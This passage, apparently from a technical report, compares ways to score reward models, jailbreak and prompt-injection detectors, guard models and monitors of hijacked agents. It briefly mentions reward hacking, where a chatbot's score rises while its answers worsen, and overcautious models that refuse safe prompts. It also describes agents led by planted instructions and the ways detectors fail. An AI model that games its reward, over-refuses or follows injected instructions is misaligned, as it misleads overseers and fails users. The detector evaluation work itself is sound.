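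Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict reward models' performance in best-of-N sampling and in training. For best-of-N, 113 reward models each picked from 16 responses to questions from seven test sets, covering mathematics, coding and general knowledge among other skills. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. For training, they used 17 reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good chatbots. Chatbots performed significantly worse when they and the reward model came from different base models, and this affected some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores.

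The correlation of 0.87 is compatible with the reversal between A and B. The 113 reward models differed widely in quality, and a much better reward model will often have the higher ROC curve at every point. A strong correlation over such a wide range doesn't show which of two similar models is better at N = 16. None of the seven test sets measured safety, so the correlation is also weak evidence that the benchmark predicts how often best-of-N returns something harmful.

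The two uses differ because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. Reinforcement learning tends to make a response more likely if it scores above the chatbot's current average and less likely if it scores below, and the effect is stronger the further the score is from the average. A reward model that gives 0.51 to a good response and 0.50 to a bad one therefore has a much weaker effect than one that gives 1 and 0, although both have the same pairwise accuracy.

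Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores across the chatbot's current responses. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the true quality of responses by a given amount. The bound doubles when the variance falls to an eighth of its original value, however accurate the reward model is.

They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot on several reward models, with all scores on the same scale. One reward model, built for the test, ordered every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. It improved the chatbot more slowly than less accurate reward models did. The reward model with the highest variance, 0.63, correctly ordered only 66% of pairs of the chatbot's own responses.

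After one pass through the training data, the chatbot's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the chatbot's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The exact values are not reliable because they come from only a handful of reward models, including the artificial one. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because an inaccurate reward model can lead to reward hacking, in which the chatbot's score keeps rising while its responses get worse.

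Reward variance also depends on the chatbot. A reward model may clearly separate one chatbot's typical responses but give another's nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the chatbot being trained, which a single leaderboard can't reflect.

### Misorderings that training forgives

Shang and colleagues tried to repair pairwise accuracy by counting only the errors that are likely to damage training. Their measure, harm-aware accuracy, uses "harm" to mean this damage, not dangerous content. Suppose that a chatbot's responses to a prompt have an average score of 2, and that the reward model gives 0.5 to the better of two responses and 1 to the worse. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but training will tend to make both responses less likely because both score below the average. Harm-aware accuracy therefore excludes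 a misordering if every worse response scores below the chatbot's average. The error would still count if the worse response had scored 3, which is above the average.

They also prove that some errors speed up training. In one simulation, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre response is much more likely at the start, training concentrates on it and stalls there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay, but ordinary accuracy still penalises it for the error.

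To test the new measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models, each with 13 reward models. The language models came from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families and had 1 to 3 billion parameters. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for the true quality of responses. They then checked how well each version of accuracy predicted which reward models would improve a language model most.

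Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing a reward model by harm-aware accuracy usually sacrificed less of the possible improvement. But harm-aware accuracy's correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4, and some of the correlations in the study were negative. Giving more weight to responses that the language model was likely to produce didn't consistently help. Shang and colleagues found similar trends when a GPT model judged the results instead of ArmoRM, so the weak correlations are not due only to the use of ArmoRM.

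They suggest that the correlations stay low because rankings contain only coarse information about how good each response is, and because benchmarks often lack the prompts and responses that come up in training. In their experiments, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much weaker predictor of the results than accuracy on pairs from the training data.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment instead of only producing a number. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. *R-Align* then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of its abilities, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

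Accuracy on pairs can predict training results better if the pairs match the intended use. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which one response follows a particular user's preferences and the other violates them, while both are of good general quality. They report that accuracy on these pairs correlates better with both best-of-N and PPO results than accuracy on earlier personalisation benchmarks does. They judged those results by the same kind of user preferences they had used to build the pairs. To predict safety, a developer would similarly need to use pairs that differ in the relevant harms and check the trained chatbot for those harms.

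### Weighting pairs by damage

Harm-aware accuracy doesn't consider what a response contains. If two wrong winners both score above the chatbot's average, a dull answer and a recipe for a nerve agent count the same. A safety-weighted score would give each pair a weight equal to the damage from the worse response minus the damage from the better one:

weighted accuracy = total weight of correctly ordered pairs / total weight of all pairs.

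Trusting the reward model instead of always picking the better response adds damage per pair equal to (1 − weighted score) × average weight. For best-of-2, the weighted score therefore ranks reward models by expected damage, as long as the test has the same mix of pairs as actual use.

In the example based on the response set from Mu and colleagues, suppose that an ideal refusal does no damage, a flawed refusal does 1 unit and the forbidden content does 100. If each pair is weighted by the difference in damage between its two responses, the five pairs have weights of 1, 1, 100, 99 and 99. Both reward models had an unweighted pairwise accuracy of 0.60. With these weights, the model that ranks the forbidden content above the flawed refusals has an accuracy of 0.34, and the model that ranks the flawed refusals above the ideal refusal has 0.99.

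The hardest part is choosing the damage values. Developers already use weights in training when annotators grade how much better one response is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes schemes that assign weights of 3, 2 and 1 to "significantly better", "better" and "slightly better", and argues that nobody has a principled way to choose these numbers. The paper's method learns from the data where annotators draw the lines between grades. This shows how annotators use the words, but not how much damage a response does. An annotator could reasonably use "significantly better" both for a clear essay over a muddled one and for a refusal over bomb-making instructions. Weights from 1 to 3 also can't represent one error doing 100 times as much damage as another.

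Afsharrad and colleagues measure how severe an error is by its margin, the amount by which the worse response outscores the better one. On the benchmark RewardBench, a standard reward model made 433 errors with an average margin of 3.8, and their model made 282 with an average margin of 0.5. These margins are comparable only if both models' scores are on the same scale. Errors with wide margins can mislead training, but the margin doesn't matter in best-of-N, where a dangerous answer that scores highest reaches the user whether it wins by 0.01 or by 20.

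Large weights also make the score noisy. If 990 pairs have a weight of 1 and 10 pairs have a weight of 1,000, the 10 pairs make up 91% of the total weight, and a single error among them lowers the score by 9 percentage points. To reduce this noise, a developer would need many more pairs with severe harms than most general benchmarks contain. Adding them changes how often each kind of pair occurs in the test, so the weights must also correct for how often the chatbot would produce each kind.

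Wrongful refusals also need a weight, because if only harmful answers count as damage, a reward model that prefers every refusal gets a perfect score. Mu and colleagues warn that human preference data can make a model overly cautious when annotators lack precise instructions. Training with their rule-based method made a model about as safe as training on human safety feedback did, but with substantially fewer refusals of safe prompts. A test that contained only requests the chatbot should refuse would not have shown this advantage.

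Even with good weights, weighted pairwise accuracy only measures how well a reward model chooses between two responses. A reward model that ranks 1% of unacceptable responses above everything else would have a weighted accuracy of 0.99 if all its pairs had equal weight, but best-of-1,000 sampling would still return one of those responses almost every time. A developer who plans to draw 1,000 responses has to test the reward model on large sets of responses and add up the damage from the ones it selects.

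## Checking whether the metrics disagree about which classifier is better

An evaluator can first plot both ROC curves on the same axes. If one curve lies above the other at every false positive rate, that filter catches more harm for any given number of false alarms. With well-chosen thresholds, it also has the lower loss at every cost ratio R and every base rate. Its AUC, average precision and best F1 are all higher too, so choosing by AUC picks the better filter. If the curves cross, as those of filters A and B do, each filter usually has the lower loss at some values of R.

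### Lines of equal cost

Hand's formula gives the cost ratio at which both ends of a straight line on the ROC plot have the same loss. Rearranged, it gives the slope of the lines along which the loss is constant for a chosen R:

(1 − π) / (πR).

*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* calls these iso-performance lines. Lines further up and to the left have lower loss, so the best setting touches the highest line with the required slope. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, the slope is about 10 at R = 100, and the highest such line touches A's corner. At R = 1,000 the slope is about 1, and the highest line touches B's corner. A line through both corners has a slope of 3.33, which corresponds to R = 300, the ratio at which the better classifier changes from A to B.

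The same geometry can show that a filter is never the best choice. Suppose a third filter, C, has a recall of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05. At that FPR it catches more than A (0.62) or B (0.45), so its curve crosses both of theirs. But the line between A's corner and B's passes above C's corner, at a recall of 0.73. On the 1-in-1,000 traffic, A has a lower error cost than C whenever R is below 400, and B has a lower error cost than C whenever R is above 250. C is therefore never the best of the three, even though its AUC of 0.825 is higher than A's. Even an operator who wants an FPR of exactly 5% doesn't need C, because sending a random five-ninths of requests through A and the rest through B gives that FPR with a recall of 0.73.

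When two filters' curves cross, each filter usually has the lower loss at some cost ratios, but not always. A curve's convex hull is the outline formed by joining its outermost points with straight lines, and only settings on the hull can have the lowest loss at some cost ratio R. If the first filter's curve sags below its hull, the second filter's curve can rise above the first curve there and still stay under the first filter's hull everywhere. In that case, no cost ratio favours the second filter. An evaluator should therefore draw both filters' hulls and check whether the hulls cross.

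### Cost curves

A ROC plot shows the errors but not the loss. Drummond and Holte (2006), in *Cost Curves*, plot the loss itself. The horizontal axis combines the cost ratio and the base rate into one number,

x = πR / (πR + 1 − π),

which runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses do. The vertical axis gives the loss as a share of what the operator would lose by getting every item wrong:

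y = x(1 − recall) + (1 − x)FPR.

Each threshold becomes a straight line from its FPR on the left edge to its miss rate on the right. Filter A's line rises from 0.01 to 0.40. Filter B's line is flat at 0.10, because B misses 10% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones. Flagging nothing gives a line from 0 to 1, and flagging everything gives a line from 1 to 0. A filter's cost curve follows whichever of its lines is lowest at each x.

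| R at 1 in 1,000 | x | Flag nothing | Filter A | Filter B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The lines for A and B cross at x = 0.23 whatever the base rate. This corresponds to R = 300 on the 1-in-1,000 traffic and R = 0.3 on a balanced test set. A team that is unsure of both the base rate and R can mark a single range of x on the axis. On the 1-in-1,000 traffic, the phishing team's range for R corresponds to x between 0.05 and 0.50, which includes the crossing.

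Flach and colleagues explain that a point on the ROC plot corresponds to a line on the cost plot, and a straight stretch of the hull corresponds to a point where two lines meet. Drummond and Holte prefer cost curves for most purposes, partly because an evaluator can draw confidence intervals on them and see whether the difference between two classifiers is significant. A cost curve assumes the best threshold at every x, so an operator who can't move the threshold should read the line for that threshold instead.

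### A crossing between two jailbreak detectors

Papers seldom show enough of the ROC curves to check directly whether they cross, but many report the AUC and the recall at one or two false positive rates (FPRs), which is often enough to prove a crossing. If one detector has the higher AUC and the other has the higher recall at an FPR of 1%, the curves must cross, because the first detector must have higher recall at some other FPR.

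Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) published the numbers needed for this check in *Beyond AUROC*. They tested five jailbreak detectors on four chat models and twelve families of attack. Four of the detectors read a chatbot's internal signals, and the fifth, a baseline, uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They set the thresholds on real users' prompts, aiming to flag 1% or 5% of harmless ones, and measured false alarms on 500 other prompts. The results for Llama-3, averaged over the attack families, were as follows.

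| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 0.174 | 0.742 |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 0.200 | 0.646 |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 0.416 | 0.683 |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 0.160 | 0.233 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 0.012 | 0.085 |

MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious examples, has the highest AUC. But the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, catches more than twice as many attacks as MTK at the strict setting. The probe's false alarm rate is also slightly lower at that setting, 0.4% against 0.6%, so it doesn't catch more attacks because of a looser threshold.

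These figures give a rough switch point. Take traffic with one attack in 1,000 requests, spread evenly over the twelve families, and use the measured false positive rates. The probe at its strict setting (FPR 0.4%) and MTK at its looser one (3.2%) then cost the same when

R = 999 × 0.028 / 0.326 ≈ 86.

At R = 50, the lowest achievable loss per million requests is about 33,200 with the probe and 44,900 with MTK, compared with 50,000 with no detector. At R = 500, it is about 188,500 with the probe and 161,000 with MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend emphasising recall at a 1% FPR for deployment, but that metric also has a built-in cost ratio. Both operators would choose the probe if they relied on it, but the operator with R = 500 would have a lower loss with MTK.

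The switch point is approximate, because an FPR of 0.4% is only 2 false alarms among 500 prompts. MTK's lead in AUC may also be partly luck. Its scores depend on which examples it stores, and when Tehabsim and colleagues reran it with 50 random seeds, the published seed gave the highest mean AUC on Llama-3.

Some gaps within a single attack family are more extreme. On Llama-3, MTK has an AUC of 0.918 for the SAA family but a recall of 0.002 at the 5% setting. That AUC means an SAA prompt outscores about 92% of harmless prompts on average, but it must outscore about 95% to be flagged at this setting. On Llama-2, MTK's recall for SAA jumps from 0.114 to 1.000 as the measured FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is 11 more harmless prompts flagged out of 500.

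Families other than SAA also show this pattern. In 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector with a chat model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUC of at least 0.85 but a recall below 0.20 at the 5% setting.

Tehabsim and colleagues label the comparison "Not a ranking of detectors" because they adapted HiddenDetect themselves and ported GradSafe to three of the chat models. Their attackers also didn't adapt to the detectors. Recall here counts attack prompts, many of which do no damage. In a manual audit, only 3 of 40 chatbot answers that an automated judge had marked harmful met a stricter test of actionable harm. So R here is the cost of missing one attack prompt, which may be far below the cost of one successful attack.

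### A crossing between two guard models

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) introduces a guard model of the same name for finance, medicine and law. The paper's main results are F1 scores, but an appendix gives recall at false positive rates of 1% and 5%. On the prompts in the paper's own test set, ExpGuard beats its closest rival, WildGuard, on F1 (93.3% to 84.4%), recall at the 1% rate (86.2% to 67.0%) and recall at the 5% rate (91.3% to 78.2%). On these figures, someone filtering such prompts can choose between the two models without settling on a value for R.

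On WildGuard's own test set, which classifier catches more harmful prompts depends on the false positive rate (FPR). At an FPR of 1%, ExpGuard catches 55.0% and WildGuard 46.4%, but at 5% WildGuard leads by 82.9% to 76.5%. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, ExpGuard at the 1% setting has a lower total error cost than WildGuard at the 5% setting when R, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false positive, is below about 143. Above that, WildGuard at the 5% setting has the lower cost. WildGuard has the higher F1 on this test set, 88.7% to 86.1%, so a developer who chose by F1 would pick the wrong model for any R well below 143.

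### Average precision and hijacked agents

An AI agent that reads web pages or emails can come across planted instructions and start working for an attacker. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors that look for this in records of finished sessions. One of them, a logistic regression on the agent's behaviour and choice of tools, has an AUC of 0.879. With a threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77% of test attacks and flagged 19% of sessions without attacks. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

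Its precision would be about 80% on a balanced test set, and earlier evaluations used test sets closer to balanced. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven of these evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that contained both classes. None of the eleven varied this share.

The precision also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. At the same 2% attack rate, it ranges from 0.117 if they are all ordinary to 0.039 if they are all "hard negatives" (sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks).

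Abbasi and colleagues treat such alert streams as a failure that a high AUC hides, but low precision alone doesn't show that they are a failure. Twelve false alerts per hijacked session are worthwhile for a team with R = 100 but not for one with R = 5, and neither AUC nor precision measures R. Low precision also doesn't mean that AUC ranked the detectors wrongly. Abbasi and colleagues scored six detectors by AUC and by average precision recalculated for a 2% attack rate, and the two metrics disagree on only one of the 15 pairs.

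In that pair, a monitor built on the language model Llama 3.3 checks whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. The other detector is a logistic regression on ten behavioural features, such as session length. The monitor has the higher AUC (0.856 to 0.830) but the lower average precision (0.089 to 0.152). At the threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, the monitor flags 17.3% of innocent sessions and the regression flags 28.4%, with nearly the same recall (76.9% and 79.5%). The regression's extra recall is worth the extra alerts only if R is above about 209.

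The regression has higher average precision because the sessions it ranks as most suspicious include more real attacks than the monitor's do. An analyst with time for only a few sessions a day should therefore use the regression, while a team that wants to catch three-quarters of attacks should probably use the monitor. The two classifiers' confidence intervals overlap slightly for AUC but not for average precision, so the monitor's lead on AUC is less certain than the regression's lead on average precision.

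### Disagreements that come from the threshold

F1 at a fixed threshold can favour one classifier even when the other would make fewer errors of both kinds at a different threshold. On the financial responses in Choi and colleagues' test set, the guard model Aegis-Guard-D has an F1 of 91.8%, against 82.4% for WildGuard. At their default thresholds, Aegis-Guard-D catches 85.8% of harmful responses with an FPR of 8.3%, and WildGuard catches 70.4% with an FPR of 1.0%. But if the operator lowers WildGuard's threshold, it can catch 95.6% at an FPR of 5%. That is better than Aegis-Guard-D's default setting at any cost ratio, because both kinds of error are rarer. F1 ranks Aegis-Guard-D first only because WildGuard's default threshold is too strict to give it a high F1.

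A similar comparison on the Aegis 2.0 test prompts is harder to interpret. WildGuard has a higher F1 than Llama-Guard3, 80.8% to 76.4%, although it blocks 41.2% of safe prompts and Llama-Guard3 blocks 6.5%. For an operator who has to use the default thresholds on traffic with one harmful prompt in 1,000, WildGuard has the lower total error cost only if R is above about 1,300. If the operator can tune both models to an FPR of 1%, WildGuard catches 4.6% of harmful prompts and Llama-Guard3 catches 44.1%. The published figures don't show whether Llama-Guard3 could catch as many harmful prompts as WildGuard at an FPR of 41%, so they don't prove that the curves cross.

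*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares detectors of prompt injection, the planting of instructions that a chatbot then follows. One detector adds hand-written rules to a classifier based on text embeddings. On the paper's largest test set, the rules raise macro-F1 from 0.715 to 0.730, the best result there, but leave AUC and recall at every reported FPR unchanged. The rules changed some decisions without improving the ranking of prompts, as measured by these metrics.

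The same detector also has a higher macro-F1 than one built on the language model RoBERTa, 0.730 to 0.637. But at an FPR of 1%, it catches only 6.3% of attacks, while the RoBERTa detector catches 11.8%. The RoBERTa detector also has a slightly higher AUC, 0.812 to 0.803. Akinrele and Gowda chose each threshold on 149 prompts from other datasets, and the RoBERTa detector's threshold probably didn't transfer well.

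Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much a threshold's false-alarm rate can rise on prompts from a different source. They set thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With these thresholds, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chat model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded 5%. The thresholds were set on only 200 Dolly prompts, so chance alone could push the rate to about 9%, but thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts produced fewer false alarms.

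This drift reversed the ranking of MTK and GradSafe. With the Dolly thresholds, MTK detected 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 and GradSafe detected 77.5%, but MTK also flagged 23.6% of harmless user prompts, compared with 7.8% for GradSafe. After Tehabsim and colleagues reset both thresholds using real prompts, GradSafe detected 69.7% of attacks and MTK detected 57.0%.

### Disagreements that come from the test data

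A different cost ratio won't explain why a detector leads on one dataset and trails on another by the same metric. Abbasi and colleagues found that giving a logistic regression the names of the tools an agent used raised its AUC by 0.049 when every tool in the test had also appeared in training. When they hid the tool names at test time, its AUC was 0.043 lower than that of a version trained without them. The ranking flipped when roughly half of the tool calls involved unknown tools. In a related model, randomly hiding tools during training removed the reversal.

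They saw a much larger flip when they changed benchmarks. On AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic sessions, a classifier that counts words has an AUC of 0.999 and the Llama 3.3 monitor has one of 0.856. On recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, the word counter trained on AgentDrift falls to 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the monitor reaches 0.930. The word counter had learned patterns in the text that AgentDrift's generator produces. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones.

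Akinrele and Gowda report a similar change for LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner. On their largest test set, it has the highest AUC and the highest recall at a 1% FPR of the detectors they compare. On a set whose harmless prompts are designed to resemble attacks, it catches none of the attacks at that FPR.

### Disagreements that may be noise

On that second test set, a detector that counts words and short phrases has a higher AUC than one built on the language model DeBERTa (0.923 to 0.878), but lower recall at a 1% FPR (0.232 to 0.352). This apparent crossing could be due to chance. The set has only 339 harmless prompts, so a 1% FPR allows just three false alarms. Akinrele and Gowda also trained each detector on three different splits of the data, and DeBERTa's recall had a standard deviation of 0.19 across them, which is larger than the gap between the two detectors.

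The test set drawn from the same sources as the training data has 40 harmless prompts, so one false alarm is already a false positive rate (FPR) of 2.5%. Recall at 1% FPR is therefore recall with no false alarms, and the highest-scoring harmless prompt sets the threshold. DeBERTa's lead over RoBERTa on this measure, 0.74 to 0.55, is weak evidence for what Akinrele and Gowda call a noteworthy trade-off.

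MTK has its own source of noise, which is the draw of its stored examples. With the test prompts fixed, its recall for SAA on the chat model Mistral ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which examples were drawn.

### How often the error costs decide

We can use the published tables to count how many pairs of classifiers switch order on the same data when only the weighting of errors changes.

| Study | Measures compared | Pairs that change order |
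|---|---|---|
| Tehabsim and colleagues | AUC and recall at 1% FPR | 10 of 40 |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | AUC and recall at 5% FPR | 4 of 40 |
| Abbasi and colleagues | AUC and average precision at 2% attacks | 1 of 15 |
| Choi and colleagues, prompts in their test set | Recall at 1% and at 5% FPR | 2 of 28 |
| Choi and colleagues, responses in their test set | Recall at 1% and at 5% FPR | 13 of 66 |

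So these reversals affect somewhere between a fifteenth and a quarter of pairs. The upper figure is probably too high. In four of Tehabsim and colleagues' ten reversals at 1%, the detector that caught more attacks also raised more false alarms on the test prompts, so a looser threshold could explain its lead. Some of the gaps in Choi and colleagues' results are a percentage point or less. Each classifier also appears in several pairs, and Tehabsim and colleagues set out to show where AUC falls short. The reward models that change order between pairs and best-of-N, and the risk models for tamoxifen, are further examples of reversals, but they don't help estimate how common reversals are.

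The metrics can disagree even when the gap in AUC is large. On Llama-2, MTK has an AUC of 0.935 and the perplexity baseline only 0.574, yet at a 1% FPR perplexity catches 17.1% of attacks and MTK 12.5%. Perplexity catches every SAA prompt, and these make up about half of the attacks it catches, but it catches few attacks written in fluent English.

Most people use such a table only to pick the best classifier, and the reversals matter more for that choice than the share of reversed pairs suggests. The detector with the highest AUC also had the highest recall at a 5% FPR on three of Tehabsim and colleagues' four chat models, but on only one of them at a 1% FPR.

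## Choosing a scoring rule that fits the deployment

When two ROC curves cross, the right scoring rule depends on what the operator knows and on what limits the number of flags. Some operators can say how many false alarms a miss is worth. Others must keep wrongful refusals under a limit or have a fixed number of reviewers. Many can only give a range for the cost ratio R. Flores and colleagues consider this last situation the most common in practice, but fewer than 15% of the binary-classifier papers they surveyed used a metric suited to it.

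### When the operator knows R

An operator who has settled on a value of R should compare filters by their expected loss at that R. Medical researchers often report the same information as net benefit. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, define it as the share of cases that are true positives minus a weighted share that are false positives. The weight is the odds at the lowest risk for which a doctor would act. That risk is the cost proportion c, so the odds are 1/R and

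net benefit = π × recall − (1 − π) × FPR / R.

A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine needless biopsies to find one cancer, so R is 9.

On a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, filter A's net benefit at R = 100 is 600 − 9,990/100, or about 500. This equals the net benefit of a filter that catches 500 harmful requests and raises no false alarms. Filter B's net benefit is 900 − 99,900/100, or −99. Having no filter always scores zero, so the operator should switch B off. At R = 1,000, A scores 590 and B scores 800.

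Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals π − L/(1 − c), where L is the expected loss. Since π and c are the same for every filter compared, net benefit and expected loss rank the filters identically, and the operator can use whichever is easier to explain.

Assel and Vickers compare net benefit with F1 for four invented cancer tests, in a population where 20% have the disease and doctors would order a biopsy once the risk of cancer reaches 5% to 10%. The test with the highest F1 finds 60% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy patients. At the 10% threshold, it has the same net benefit as a biopsy for everyone, and at 5% its net benefit is lower than that of a biopsy for everyone. The test with the highest net benefit finds 99% of cancers and clears 47% of healthy patients, and it has the lowest F1 of the four.

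Some benchmarks set a separate penalty for each error. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) tests whether chatbots answer when they should and refuse when a question has no definite answer. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a needless refusal loses 2, and a wrong answer loses an amount that depends on the question. GPT-5.6 Sol answers 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, but Gemini gets the higher overall score (0.82 to 0.73), partly because it avoids more of the heavily penalized errors. The penalties for wrong answers are based on the judgments of language models, which repeatedly compared four questions and picked the ones where failure would have the greatest and the least consequences. Such comparisons show which errors are worse, but someone still has to decide how many needless refusals each error is as bad as.

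### When false alarms have a cap

An operator who may flag at most a fixed share of harmless requests should compare filters by their recall at that false positive rate (FPR). *Measuring classification performance* (Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams, 2019) describes a software package that reports recall at an FPR of 5% by default. At a cap of 1%, filter A catches 60% of harmful requests and filter B only 9%, because the operator can act on just a tenth of B's flags without exceeding the cap. At a cap of 10%, A catches 64% and B catches 90%.

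This comparison doesn't use R, so a cap is a poor substitute for weighting errors by R. An operator with R = 100 who considers a 10% cap tolerable will pick B, which is worse than no filter. An operator with R = 1,000 who keeps the software's 5% default will pick A, whose loss is twice B's.

Lei and colleagues prove that in their benchmark a shared budget for needless refusals is equivalent to a fixed penalty for each one, which economists call a shadow price. But the penalty that matches a given budget depends on the classifier. With a 5% cap, filter B's operator has to stop partway through its high-scoring requests, which contain 111 harmless requests for every harmful one. Without the cap, stopping there would make sense only at R = 111. Filter A runs out of high-scoring requests at an FPR of 1%. To use the rest of the allowance, its operator would have to block low-scoring requests at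 random, with 2,470 false alarms for each extra harmful request caught. The same cap therefore implies an R of 111 for B and 2,470 for A.

A cap on FPR suits an operator who cannot exceed it, such as one whose contract limits wrongful refusals. Even then, the best FPR may be below the cap. For example, an operator with R = 100 and a 5% cap should run filter A at an FPR of 1%.

### When reviewers can read only K items

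For a misuse detector with a fixed number of reviews, K, the scoring rule should be precision among the K highest-scoring items. If reviewers can read 5,000 of the million requests, precision is 5.7% for filter A and 0.9% for filter B. If they can read 100,000, it is 0.64% for A and 0.89% for B. Flores and colleagues show that precision, recall and net benefit rank classifiers in the same order once K is fixed, because R no longer affects the ranking. The test set should have the same base rate as the traffic, and K should be the same share of both.

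This rule uses only the order of the scores, so it works even if the scores are poor probabilities. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a guardrail's decision was correct. On datasets not used in training, even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, but the models were still good at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones. A review team could use such scores to decide what to read first, but a refusal filter that treated them as probabilities would set its threshold in the wrong place.

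### Brier score and log loss as averages over R

An operator who can't name a single R can average the expected loss over several. Proper scoring rules already do this. They score probability forecasts, and a forecaster gets its best average score by reporting its true probabilities. The best known is the Brier score, the mean of (y − s)², where s is the classifier's score and y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. A lower Brier score is better.

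To see the connection with error costs, suppose that the operator flags everything with a score of at least c, and that c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A harmful request with score s gets through whenever c is above s, and the miss then costs 1 − c. Its average cost is

∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − s)²/2.

A harmless request with score s is a false alarm whenever c is at most s, and then costs c. Its average cost is

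∫₀ˢ c dc = s²/2.

Both results are half of the squared error, so the expected loss averaged evenly over c is half the Brier score.

Flores and colleagues leave the factor of one half out of the result, although their cost table also charges c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. Their proof ends with twice the average loss, and one of their examples is also doubled. If 20% of cases are positive and a test flags nobody, the average loss for c between 5% and 20% is 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.175, but they report 0.35. The half disappears if the two costs add up to two, as they do in the software that Anagnostopoulos and colleagues describe. The choice doesn't affect any ranking. Here the costs still add up to one, so average losses include the half.

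Log loss is the mean of −log(probability given to the true class). It comes from the same calculation, except that the loss at each c is divided by c(1 − c) before integrating, which gives more weight to values of c near 0 and 1. Flores and colleagues describe this as an even weight over the log-odds of c. Under this weighting, the range of R from 10 to 100 counts as much as the range from 100 to 1,000.

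The Brier score puts half of its weight on values of R below 1, where a wrongful refusal is worse than a missed harm. Only 1.9% of the weight falls on values between 50 and 1,000, the phishing team's range, so the score is nearly useless for comparing filters A and B. With calibrated scores on the 1-in-1,000 traffic, the Brier score is 0.00097 for A and 0.00099 for B, against 0.00100 for an uninformative forecast that gives every request a score of 0.001. Log loss separates the filters from that forecast more clearly, since it is 26% lower for A and 22% lower for B. But both measures rank A first, and neither would change if the operator's R were 1,000.

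A Brier score near zero also doesn't show that a classifier is good when harm is rare. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that even perfect forecasts have an expected score of 0.25 if every event has a 50% chance, and a score of 0 if every outcome is certain in advance. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within one population and reporting them with a measure of practical usefulness, such as net benefit.

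### The objection that most of those costs are irrelevant

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) describes a disease that is fatal if doctors miss it but easy to cure if they catch it early. One patient in five has it. A sensitive test finds 95% of cases and correctly clears 50% of healthy patients, while a specific test finds 50% and clears 95%. Doctors would treat at a risk of 5% or more, so R is 19 and the sensitive test is clearly better, with a net benefit of 0.169 against 0.098. But if a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0, the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.41 for the sensitive test and 0.14 for the specific one. Declaring everyone healthy scores 0.20, so the Brier score ranks treating nobody above using the sensitive test.

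Replacing the ones and zeros with calibrated probabilities brings the scores closer, to 0.139 and 0.117, but doesn't reverse their order. Assel and colleagues accept the Brier score for some purposes, such as comparing versions of a model early in its development, but reject it for deciding which test doctors should use.

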